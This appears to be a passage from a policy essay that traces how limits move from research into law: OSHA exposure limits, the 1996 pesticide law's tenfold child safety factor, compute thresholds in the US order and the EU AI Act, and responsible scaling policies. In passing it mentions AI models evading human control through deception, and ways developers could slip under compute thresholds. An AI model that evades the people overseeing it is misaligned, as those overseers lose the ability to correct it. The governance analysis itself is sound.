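OSHA now describes many of its limits as "outdated and inadequate" on its website. Since 1970 it has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 agents. *OSHA chemical exposure standards dangerously out of date*, an article in the industry magazine ISHN, reported that 95% of the limits had not changed since 1971. OSHA asked the public for ideas in *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014) but has not replaced the old list.

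OSHA has instead publicized alternatives to its limits. ISHN's *OSHA focuses on outdated permissible exposure limits* reported that on 24 October 2013 the agency put its limits online beside those of ACGIH, NIOSH and California, which enforces a more extensive list of its own. OSHA recommends that employers consider these alternatives, and it requires manufacturers to print ACGIH's values on chemical safety data sheets. ACGIH's newer values thus reach workplaces as information, which is closer to the use the association wanted in 1968. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* still contains the warning about "fine lines" and adds that the values "are not regulatory or consensus standards".

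EHS Today's *With New Web Resources, OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't Protect Workers* reports that both ACGIH and NIOSH had recommended a limit of 20 ppm for acetonitrile by 2013. OSHA's limit is still 40 ppm, as in the 1968 booklet, so an employer whose workers breathe 30 ppm all day complies with the federal limit but exceeds the newer recommendation by 50%.

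## An advocacy group's pesticide report and the 1996 food safety law

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to tighten its limits on pesticide residues in food by an extra factor of ten to protect children, unless it has reliable data showing that a different margin is safe. Congress thus made uncertainty a reason for a stricter limit, whereas OSHA had dropped most of ACGIH's warnings about uncertainty when it made the association's exposure values law.

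Two outside reports preceded the 1996 Act. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that also sues and lobbies, published one in February 1989 with a national publicity campaign. A committee of scientists published the other in 1993 at Congress's request. The scientists' report has the better documented link to the law, though the NRDC's campaign is more famous.

### How NRDC estimated the risk

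NRDC's *Intolerable Risk* (1989) covered 23 chemicals found in common fruits and vegetables, and the cancer and nerve damage that might result from consuming these chemicals in the first six years of life. The two-year study was mainly an analysis of government data on what people eat and how much pesticide remains on their food.

An estimate of this kind starts with the dose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that apple juice contains 0.1 mg of a pesticide per kilogram and that a child and an adult each drink 300 grams a day. Both swallow 0.03 mg. That is 0.002 mg per kilogram of body weight for a 15 kg child and about 0.0004 mg for a 70 kg adult, so the child's dose is nearly five times the adult's. The researchers then multiply the dose by the chemical's cancer potency, which is usually estimated from studies of laboratory animals given much larger doses.

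NRDC found that preschoolers were more exposed than adults to almost all of the 23 pesticides. Their exposure was at least four times as high for most of the pesticides, and nine to twelve times as high for some, according to Robin Whyatt, who set out the scientific case in the *Journal of Pesticide Reform* that autumn.

The report's headline estimate was that eight of the pesticides might cause cancer in 5,500 to 6,200 children at some point in their lives because of what they ate before age six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Preschoolers Face ‘Intolerable Risk’ From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989). The highest risk came from daminozide, a chemical sold as Alar, which growers sprayed on apples. NRDC expected one extra cancer for every 1,100 children who consumed a lot of apple juice and applesauce, about 910 times the one-in-a-million risk that federal regulators accepted.

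Whyatt acknowledged that few pesticides had been tested for whether they harmed the young more than adults, and that human data were generally lacking. Young animals had been more susceptible to 12 of the 14 carcinogens that NRDC reviewed, but they tended to resist kidney poisons better than adults did. She also explained that any cancer caused by exposure in infancy usually appears late in life, not in childhood.

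### What television viewers heard

CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast a segment on Alar on 26 February 1989, the day before NRDC released its report. Apple growers later sued, and the Ninth Circuit's *Auvil v. CBS "60 Minutes"* (1995) quotes the statements they objected to. The presenter, Ed Bradley, opened by calling the chemical "the most potent cancer-causing agent in our food supply" and attributed that conclusion to scientific experts. But he also said that children "may someday" develop cancer, which made clear that the harm was uncertain and could be years away.

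Other statements in the segment were firmer. Viewers heard that one preschooler in about 4,000 "will develop cancer" from the eight pesticides, and that the EPA knew the chemical was going to cause cancer in thousands of children. The one-in-4,000 figure is consistent with NRDC's total, since there were roughly 22 million American children under six. But the wording had changed from "may" to "will", which made an estimate from animal tests and food surveys sound like a forecast.

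The broadcast's focus on apples also changed the message. NRDC had studied 23 chemicals on many foods, and its scientist Lawrie Mott warned that avoiding apples alone would not protect a child. But people stopped buying apples, schools took them out of cafeterias, and supermarkets cleared them from their shelves. Growers lost millions of dollars, and many lost their homes and livelihoods.

### Objections and replies

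The EPA rejected NRDC's conclusion before the report was officially released. John Moore, the agency's acting deputy administrator, said that food with legal residues was safe for people of all ages and that the EPA already allowed for children's higher exposure. California's agriculture department called NRDC's figures "irresponsible fear-mongering" and put the cancer risk from daminozide below two in ten million. A spokesman for pesticide manufacturers pointed out that Americans were living longer.

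The EPA's findings on Alar are hard to reconcile with these assurances. The agency had classified daminozide as a probable human carcinogen in 1985. An EPA administrator admitted on *60 Minutes* that the agency had known of a cancer risk for sixteen years, and blamed its regulations for the delay in removing the chemical. The agency also estimated that Alar's breakdown product exposed the general population to fifty times the acceptable risk. If the acceptable risk is one in a million, this is at least 250 times California's figure and about one-eighteenth of NRDC's figure for heavy apple consumers. The three figures describe different groups of people, so they need not agree. The EPA's estimate supports NRDC's claim that the risk was above the federal standard, but it does not confirm the size of NRDC's estimate for children.

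The growers' main scientific objection was that nobody had studied whether people who ate daminozide developed more cancer, or measured the cancer risk to children from pesticides on fruit. The court accepted that such studies did not exist but held that animal tests are a legitimate way to assess human risk. The lack of studies on children also did not disprove that those who eat more of a carcinogen face more danger. The growers lost because they had not produced enough evidence for a jury to find the broadcast false; the court did not rule that it was true. The judges also refused to consider the segment's overall message, because Washington State law applied to individual statements. The growers therefore had no claim if each sentence was defensible, even if the emphasis on apples misled viewers.

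Mott replied that NRDC did not want to frighten parents into withholding fruit and vegetables. She wanted them to press officials for monitoring and bans. PBS's *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, a later defence of the warning, concedes that the public overreacted by mistaking a long-term, cumulative threat for an immediate one. It adds that the EPA decided in late 1989 to ban Alar, and that later studies, including one by the manufacturer Uniroyal, confirmed the earlier ones. These points are a good defence of the claim that Alar was a carcinogen worth removing, but a weaker defence of the exact number of children, which depended on NRDC's estimates of diet and residues as well as on the animal tests.

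### Congress had already asked for a study

In 1988, Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences to study children and pesticides, according to *Pesticides in the Diets of Infants and Children* (1993), a report by the Academy's research arm, the National Research Council. NRDC's campaign began in February 1989, so it cannot have caused the study. Moore mentioned the study in his response to NRDC, though he described it as the EPA's request and expected the results in 1990.

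The campaign may still have made legislators more eager to act on the results, but there is better evidence that NRDC influenced the Act through a lawsuit. A 1958 provision, the Delaney Clause, barred cancer-causing additives from processed food, however small the risk. When the EPA tried in 1988 to ease restrictions on several pesticides with very small cancer risks, NRDC sued and won. The court said only Congress could change the clause, so manufacturers needed a new statute. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection*, a history of the EPA's work on the subject, describes the 1996 Act as a compromise between the public's concern for children and industry's objection to the clause's inflexibility.

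Needleman, Reigart and colleagues (2005), in *Benefits and Risks of Pesticide Testing on Humans*, give a simpler account, in which only growing evidence of children's vulnerability prompted the Act. One co-author worked at NRDC. They also report that both houses passed the Act unanimously, with support from pediatricians, environmentalists and pesticide manufacturers. The manufacturers' support is easier to explain if they were getting something in return. Byrd (1997), in *Goodbye Pesticides?*, notes that the groups who fight over pesticides usually cancel out one another's influence. Byrd, a consulting toxicologist, thought laboratory results from Tulane University had also helped speed the Act's passage.

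The 1993 National Academies report gave Congress a scientific basis for the provisions on children. The committee found that regulators looked only at average exposure across the whole population, which hid differences by age. It stressed that data on diets and residues were so patchy that its worked examples showed how to estimate exposure and did not represent what children actually consumed. Five outside scientists reviewed the report for the Council for Agricultural Science and Technology and judged it thorough, balanced and objective (*Pesticides in the Diets of Infants and Children Scientists' Review*, 1993).

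The committee had called its report an assessment of methodology and had not tried to estimate what proportion of children were at risk. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the Clinton administration, environmental groups and the media ignored these limits and presented the report as proof that weak standards were endangering children. The complaint is fair if they did. But Congress could use the report without knowing how many children were at risk, because it was deciding what the EPA should do while that number was unknown.

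### How missing data became a default

Before 1996, the EPA usually began with the highest dose that caused no harm in animals and divided it by 100. The 100 combined a factor of ten for differences between animals and people with another ten for differences among people. The Act added a further "tenfold margin of safety" for infants and children, to account for possible harm before or after birth and for gaps in the data. The EPA describes the added margin as a direct response to the Academy's recommendation, but there is no similar documentary evidence that the law drew on NRDC's report.

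Take a pesticide whose no-effect dose in animals is 10 mg per kilogram of body weight a day:

10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 mg/kg a day

0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 mg/kg a day

For a 15 kg child, the highest daily dose that the EPA would consider safe falls from 1.5 mg to 0.15 mg. The agency then compares this dose with the child's expected exposure from food, drinking water and use around the home. If exposure is too high, the agency may ban some uses or change the directions for spraying.

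The EPA may use a different margin "only if, on the basis of reliable data", that margin will be safe for infants and children. Lawyers call this kind of default a rebuttable presumption, and the EU AI Act contains one for models trained with very large amounts of computing. Previously, a manufacturer with no data on young animals faced no extra factor for children. The 1996 law makes the limit ten times lower in that case, which gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for the missing study.

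The default also spares the EPA a problem that OSHA had in 1992, when a court rejected OSHA's exposure limits partly because the agency had not explained its safety factors. Congress itself turned the caveat about missing data on children into a default factor of ten, so the EPA must justify only departures from it.

Critics thought the added safety factor was unnecessary. The Cato commentary quotes the 1993 report as saying that differences between children and adults are usually less than about tenfold, and suggests that existing safety factors might already cover them. They might, if children differ from adults no more than adults differ from one another. But the existing factor for differences among people has to cover illness, genetics and old age as well as childhood, and later research suggests that sensitivity varies more than tenfold in some cases. Settling the question for a particular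 pesticide required testing it on young animals.

The EPA describes the extra factor as a rule for threshold effects, harms that appear only above a certain dose, so it does not apply directly to the cancer risk in NRDC's headline. Estimates such as one cancer in 4,000 children normally assume that any dose adds some risk, which leaves no harmless dose to divide by the factor. The factor is more relevant to the other half of NRDC's report, on damage to the nervous system.

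### How often the EPA applies the full factor

The EPA has used the full factor in a minority of its decisions. The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits agencies for Congress, made the first large count in *Children and Pesticides* (2000) and a second in 2013. *Application of the Food Quality Protection Act children's health safety factor* (Naidenko, 2020) reviewed 59 pesticides and summarised earlier counts, including one the National Research Council published in 2006.

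| Review | Decisions counted | No extra factor | Tenfold factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAO, 2000 | 105 pesticides, 1996 to March 2000 | 56 (53%) | 21 (20%) |
| National Research Council, 2006 | 59 pesticides | 48 (81%) | 5 (8%) |
| GAO, 2013 | 412 pesticides, 1996 to 2012 | 251 (61%) | 89 (22%) |
| Naidenko, 2020 | 41 pesticides other than organophosphates, long-term exposure through food | 36 (88%) | 3 (7%) |
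| Naidenko, 2020 | 12 organophosphates | 1 (8%) | 11 (92%) |

Most of the remaining decisions used a factor of three, roughly the square root of ten. The EPA sometimes treats the tenfold factor as two parts of about three each, as National Law Review's *EPA Reevaluates and Reduces the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethroids* explains. One part covers how a child's body absorbs and removes a chemical, and the other covers how the chemical acts on the body's cells. If data resolve only one part, a factor of three remains for the other. In the worked example, this would give a limit of about 0.03 mg/kg.

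The percentages come from different samples, so they do not form a trend. The GAO based its counts on the EPA's records of its decisions. Naidenko, who worked for the Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, selected the most heavily used pesticides, those that government tests often found on produce, and a group of organophosphates (insecticides that attack the nervous system). Some of the documents she counted were drafts. Her results also depend on the route of exposure, since the EPA added a factor for 41% of the non-organophosphates when it assessed inhalation.

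EPA officials told GAO that they consider whether the toxicity studies and exposure data are complete and whether fetuses or infants are especially sensitive. They drop the safety factor if the data are complete and the young either show no special harm or show it only above a well-defined dose. EPA's *Determination of the Appropriate FQPA Safety Factor(s) in Assessing Pesticide Tolerances* explains part of the reasoning. If the agency takes its no-effect dose from young animals, the limit already reflects their sensitivity, and another factor could count it twice.

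A low percentage could therefore mean either that companies supplied good studies or that the EPA accepted poor ones, and the counts cannot show which. GAO did not assess the quality of the data in 2000, though a consultant who examined three decisions for it found them reasonable. Of the eight experts GAO consulted for its later review, all the academics were surprised at how often the EPA had reduced the factor, while those from industry said the decisions were generally what they expected.

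The critics' best argument is that a complete set of studies can still miss a harm that nobody tested for. Whyatt wrote in 1989 that federal rules did not require tests of how low doses affect learning, memory or behaviour. In 2006 the EPA's inspector general found that required testing still did not evaluate these sufficiently in developing animals. NRDC made a similar point when it urged the EPA to apply a strong presumption in favour of the full factor.

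Courts have required the EPA to explain its reductions but have not stopped them. In *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), the Ninth Circuit accepted the agency's data for four of seven pesticides but found its reasoning inadequate for the other three. NRDC partly won its case about the insecticide dichlorvos, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, in 2011. The next year, the EPA gave a longer explanation but kept the same threefold factor. It admitted that it had used "a form of short-hand that hid rather than elucidated its reasoning".

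The new requirements changed few limits at first. By April 2000 the EPA had reassessed 1,833 limits and left 1,421 (77.5%) unchanged. It raised 175, lowered 139 and revoked 98. Officials said the old limits had been cautious enough to pass the stricter test. The effect on organophosphates was much larger. The EPA applied the full factor to chlorpyrifos, then the most widely used household pesticide in the country, and in June 2000 the manufacturer agreed to end nearly all home uses and accept lower residues on apples, grapes and tomatoes. Total organophosphate use fell by 70% between 2000 and 2012, which Naidenko credits partly to the Act.

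Chlorpyrifos later became the main example of how much depends on the words "reliable data". The EPA applied the tenfold factor to the pesticide again in 2016, then reduced the factor to one in 2017, when it refused a petition to end the pesticide's use on food. The agency relied on an unpublished study from the manufacturer, Dow AgroSciences. In that study, the dose that measurably inhibited an enzyme in the nervous system was 0.8 mg/kg a day for young female rats and 1.0 for adults, a difference too small to call for an extra factor. Naidenko objected that studies of exposed children had found harm to their development, which a test of enzyme levels in rats was not designed to detect.

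## Compute thresholds: from research papers to legal triggers

Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI need a way to decide which developers to cover. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers had to report to the government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act of June 2024 sets its threshold at 10^25.

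Researchers had suggested using compute thresholds as legal triggers, but they warned that little could be inferred from the amount of compute. The EU wrote more of those warnings into its law than the United States did. The American threshold lasted less than fifteen months.

### Why a regulator would count operations

Regulation would ideally depend on how dangerous a model is, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and tests of finished models are laborious, disputed and open to gaming. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute avoids these problems. Developers plan their compute use carefully before training, because a large run costs millions of dollars. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a developer used without seeing the model's design. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

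EU legislators also counted on this planning. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, they assumed in the AI Act's recitals that developers would know before finishing a model whether it would cross the threshold.

Compute is also loosely related to danger. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular patterns in which models trained with more compute make smaller errors on their training task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Models with smaller errors tend to be better at other tasks too, including some that are useful to criminals, such as finding flaws in software.

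### Estimating a model's compute

A common rule of thumb gives the compute for a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters, for a total of about six.

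Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

This model is 20% over the EU's threshold but uses about an eighth of the American figure. If the developer trained it on 8 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler think developers will rarely do this, because less compute means a less capable model. But close to the threshold, the loss of capability could be small enough to accept.

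The total can also be calculated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 4,400 of them would reach 10^25 operations in twelve weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips seldom run at full speed.

Estimates of the cost of 10^25 operations vary widely. Heim and Koessler put it at about $7 million, using what they call an optimistic price for rented chips and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites an estimate of tens of millions of euros from the research group Epoch AI.

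### From an appendix to the executive order

The figure of 10^26 appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023, almost four months before the order. In that paper, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences for developers of the most capable models. The 24 authors came from think tanks, universities, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some worked for businesses the rules would cover.

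"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" discusses in an appendix how a law might define frontier AI models, but makes no definite recommendation. One simple option it gives is to cover any general-purpose model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP" (floating-point operations, the usual kind of arithmetic in AI training). It also suggests the same figure for an exemption, so that small and academic developers could be sure the rules did not apply to them.

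The authors named two weaknesses of a fixed threshold. First, better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute, so models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous over time. The authors suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as new models do better on standard tests, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Second, someone could further train a freely released model that was just under the threshold. To address this, they suggested light requirements on the release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

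Biden's order, published in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The interim thresholds were 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about twelve days at full speed to reach 10^26.

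Section 4.2 of the order, which contains these numbers, cites no outside study. The best textual evidence of a link to the paper is in the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Anderljung and colleagues had listed four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order lists all of these except disinformation, and its last item repeats the quoted phrase with "or" in place of "and". Two drafters are unlikely to have chosen that wording independently, but both might have taken it from an earlier text.

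### RAND's reported part

RAND, which had suggested locks for nuclear weapons in 1958, reportedly helped to shape this order too. Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023), a reposted summary of Politico's December 2023 investigation, called RAND researchers "a driving force" behind the reporting requirements. It also said that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from a group financed by a Facebook co-founder. The group was Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk.

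RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organisation exists to research critical topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Jason Matheny, RAND's president and a former Biden White House official, had "no role" in crafting the order. Neither statement rules out that RAND's staff contributed. In September 2024, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to ask about RAND's role in the drafting.

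Some critics suspected that Open Philanthropy had in effect bought the policy. Good Ventures' grant record, *RAND Corporation*, lists a $10.5 million gift in October 2023 for Matheny to spend as he chose, part of it on research for policymakers about emerging technology. Biden signed the order on 30 October, so the October gift can hardly have paid for much of the work behind it, though Open Philanthropy had also given RAND money in April.

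Officials also came under suspicion. Ben Buchanan, an academic who advised Biden on AI, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*).

RAND probably contributed to the reporting requirements. But Politico's account does not establish who picked the 10^26 threshold, because RAND could have argued for reporting without choosing the number that triggers it.

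### The EU's presumption

The AI Act's compute threshold triggers duties less directly. The European Commission's *Article 51* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

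The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking.

A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The tenfold safety factor in the 1996 pesticide law works the same way.

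The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the Annex XIII criteria that the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, the amount of compute, the model's capabilities, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use the model.

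The Commission said it wanted to capture the most advanced models, and it cited Epoch AI for the cost of training them. The citation shows that officials used outside research on compute, but not that researchers proposed the 10^25 threshold.

### The researchers' caveats in the two texts

Heim and Koessler set out the limits of compute thresholds more fully than Anderljung and colleagues. Their paper appeared after Biden's order and only weeks before the EU adopted its Act, so it cannot have been the source of the order and is unlikely to have shaped the Act. It is still useful for judging both.

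They mainly advise using compute only as a first filter. Regulators should use a threshold to choose which models to examine, then decide what the developer has to do based on the examination. They reason that more compute correlates with lower error, lower error with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. The last is especially loose, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

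They also expected that regulators would have to revise the threshold, but could not say in which direction. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a given amount of compute then produces a more capable model. Regulators should raise it if they learn that the models it covers are harmless. Cheaper chips are another reason to raise it, because they bring smaller developers over the threshold, but raising it for that reason means accepting more risk.

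| Researchers' caveat | US order | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use compute only as a first filter | Developers must report, but need not reduce risks: kept | Developers must also reduce risks and secure the model: weakened |
| Compute is a crude proxy for risk | Capabilities are in the definition, but compute alone is the interim trigger: weakened | Developers can rebut, and the Commission can designate other models: turned into a rebuttable default |
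| Someone must revise the number | Commerce must define new conditions and update them regularly: turned into a duty | The Commission must amend the number when necessary: turned into a duty |
| Better algorithms make a fixed number less strict | Nothing: dropped | Given as a reason to amend: kept |

Heim and Koessler interpreted the first row more favorably. They thought the EU's codes of practice, which set out the duties in detail, could tailor the required precautions to each model's test results. The compute threshold would then serve as a filter again.

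The American order's weak mark in the second row also matters less than it seems to. A company that only has to file reports loses little if its model turns out to be harmless. The EU imposes heavier duties, so developers subject to them have more need of a way to be exempted.

Both governments took the need for revision seriously, unlike the officials who wrote ACGIH's exposure limits into workplace law without any provision for updates. The EU was more specific about the reasons for changing the number, but Heim and Koessler suspected that one of them, "increased hardware efficiency" in Article 51, reflected a misunderstanding. More efficient chips make compute cheaper, but they don't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous.

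The order's lower figure for biology had the least research behind it. Scaling laws for specialised biological tools, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, were not well established, and data quality matters more for these tools than for general models. The tools also need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a threshold low enough to catch them could cover many laboratories. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether such a threshold made sense.

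### Hooker's case against thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that the thresholds in both texts were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Frontier AI Regulation* had listed her among its 24 authors, but warned that not every author endorsed every claim. She also led the research lab of Cohere, which develops language models.

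Hooker first argues that smaller models now often beat larger ones. Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model from her own lab, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, she found that a growing number of large models scored below the best small one. She credits better data and training methods.

These comparisons are based on parameters, but a compute threshold is set in operations. By the rule of thumb above, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training one with 80 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. Some of the small models may therefore have caught up partly through longer training, which counts toward a compute threshold. Her examples are better evidence against judging models by size than against judging them by compute.

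Her point about inference is harder to answer. Inference is the computing a model does when someone uses it. A model that works through a problem at length, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can solve harder problems with no further training, and a threshold based on training compute misses that gain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists two more ways around a threshold. In distillation, developers train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. In fine-tuning, they adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

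Hooker also objected that neither government had justified its number. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will emerge at which scale, so a regulator cannot know whether a threshold is so low that officials must review too many harmless models, or so high that it has no effect. In July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, but far smaller models were already producing toxic text and leaking private data.

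Heim and Koessler agreed with much of this but thought Hooker had misjudged what thresholds were for. They wanted most AI rules, including those on bias and privacy, to apply regardless of how much compute a model used. In their view, the threshold was meant for large-scale dangers that might first appear in the most advanced models, and nobody had a better measure available before training.

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the magazine Transformer, conceded that small models sometimes beat larger ones but argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

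GPT-5 complicates that defence. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from its main body of text.

Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only the first stage of training, partly because post-training usually used so little compute. They expected post-training to improve models by as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, but not to let a model skip several generations. GPT-5 does not contradict that forecast, but it weakens their advice to leave post-training out. The AI Act does count it, in a recital that adds fine-tuning and synthetic data generation to the total.

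Hooker instead proposed a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. The moving threshold would keep the number from becoming outdated. But a percentile always selects some models, even in a year when none is dangerous, and if every model became more dangerous at once, regulators would still examine the same share. The index would need the kind of tests that Heim and Koessler considered too slow and unreliable for a first filter.

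### The two numbers since 2025

The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* records that President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025. The revocation also ended the Commerce Department's duty to keep the figure up to date. California used 10^26 again in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The number began as an example in an appendix, became an interim figure in Biden's order, and is now part of a statute.

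The EU has kept its threshold and explained how to contest it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers must base a rebuttal on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Rebuttals should become easier for models just over the threshold, because the Act compares them with the most advanced models, which keep improving.

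The copy of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September 2026. By then the threshold covered a different group of models from the one its drafters had in mind. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler could name only a few models above it. The largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, enough to go from 10^25 to 10^26 in about twenty months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26.

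If the Commission wants to single out the most advanced models, its stated aim in 2024, it will have to raise the threshold. But a model trained with 10^25 operations today is probably more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2024, because algorithms have improved. If the 2024 models were worth examining because of what they could do, raising the threshold would exempt more capable models from the duties those models faced.

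## Company safety frameworks: from a nonprofit's proposal to legal duties

A compute threshold determines which developers a law covers, but lawmakers must still decide what those developers have to do. The EU relies heavily on documents that the companies write, such as frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and explains what it will do if it finds them. ARC Evals, a small nonprofit that tested AI models, promoted the idea in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy". Less than two years later, the EU included a version of it in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to comply with the AI Act.

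In February 2026, seven months after the Code appeared, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and the first company to publish such a policy, gave up its pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. This raises the question of what a law can enforce when a developer writes its own rules and may change them.

### What ARC Evals proposed

ARC Evals became an independent nonprofit in December 2023 and took the name METR. Its proposal, published as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), was that a developer should work out in advance how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections. The mechanism has four steps:

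1. Name a dangerous capability, such as walking a would-be terrorist through the making of a biological weapon.
2. Test models for early signs of it.
3. Compare the results with the protections in place.
4. If the protections are too weak, strengthen them, and hold the model back or stop building more capable ones until they are ready.

In the bioweapon example, the developer has to stop users from getting this kind of help. It also has to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because a thief could run the model without restrictions. If the developer cannot control its users, it should not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as possible and build no more models with that capability until its security improves.

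METR hoped that the plan would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would halt only if tests found something dangerous. It attached several conditions:

- The developer must be ready to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly enough.
- The tests must give reliable early warnings without constant false alarms. METR was not sure that anyone could build such tests.
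- Outsiders must be able to check that the developer keeps its commitments, and the developer must not change them in a rushed or opaque way.
- A developer may continue past its own limits if rivals' work poses unacceptable risks and it has tried everything else, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe.
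- Voluntary policies do not replace regulation, and METR expected them to be insufficient.

A month after publication, METR edited the paragraph containing the last condition. Some readers had worried that others would take the proposal as an argument against regulation, or against an immediate global pause if one could be achieved. METR also cautioned against simply copying company policies into law, since outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

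### From one company to sixteen

Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, so the post cannot have been the policy's source. But METR wrote that it had been consulting "several parties" on such policies, and in a footnote it cited statements by Anthropic, a California state senator and a British minister. It credited much of the intellectual content to Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC Evals' parent organisation. METR probably influenced the first policy through conversations, though the evidence for this is METR's own account. Anthropic did not mention METR when it reviewed the policy's history in 2026.

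OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar documents. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to do the same. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The company would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and, "in the extreme", would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep risks below them. The companies would choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

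No law obliged the companies to keep these promises, which they interpreted differently. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, records that IBM summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, while Samsung published one for AI that runs on its devices. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers had already voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. Three of the four had yet to give the British safety institute this access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

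The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to a statement quoted in Tech Monitor. He soon helped write the EU's Code.

### The Code and the law behind it

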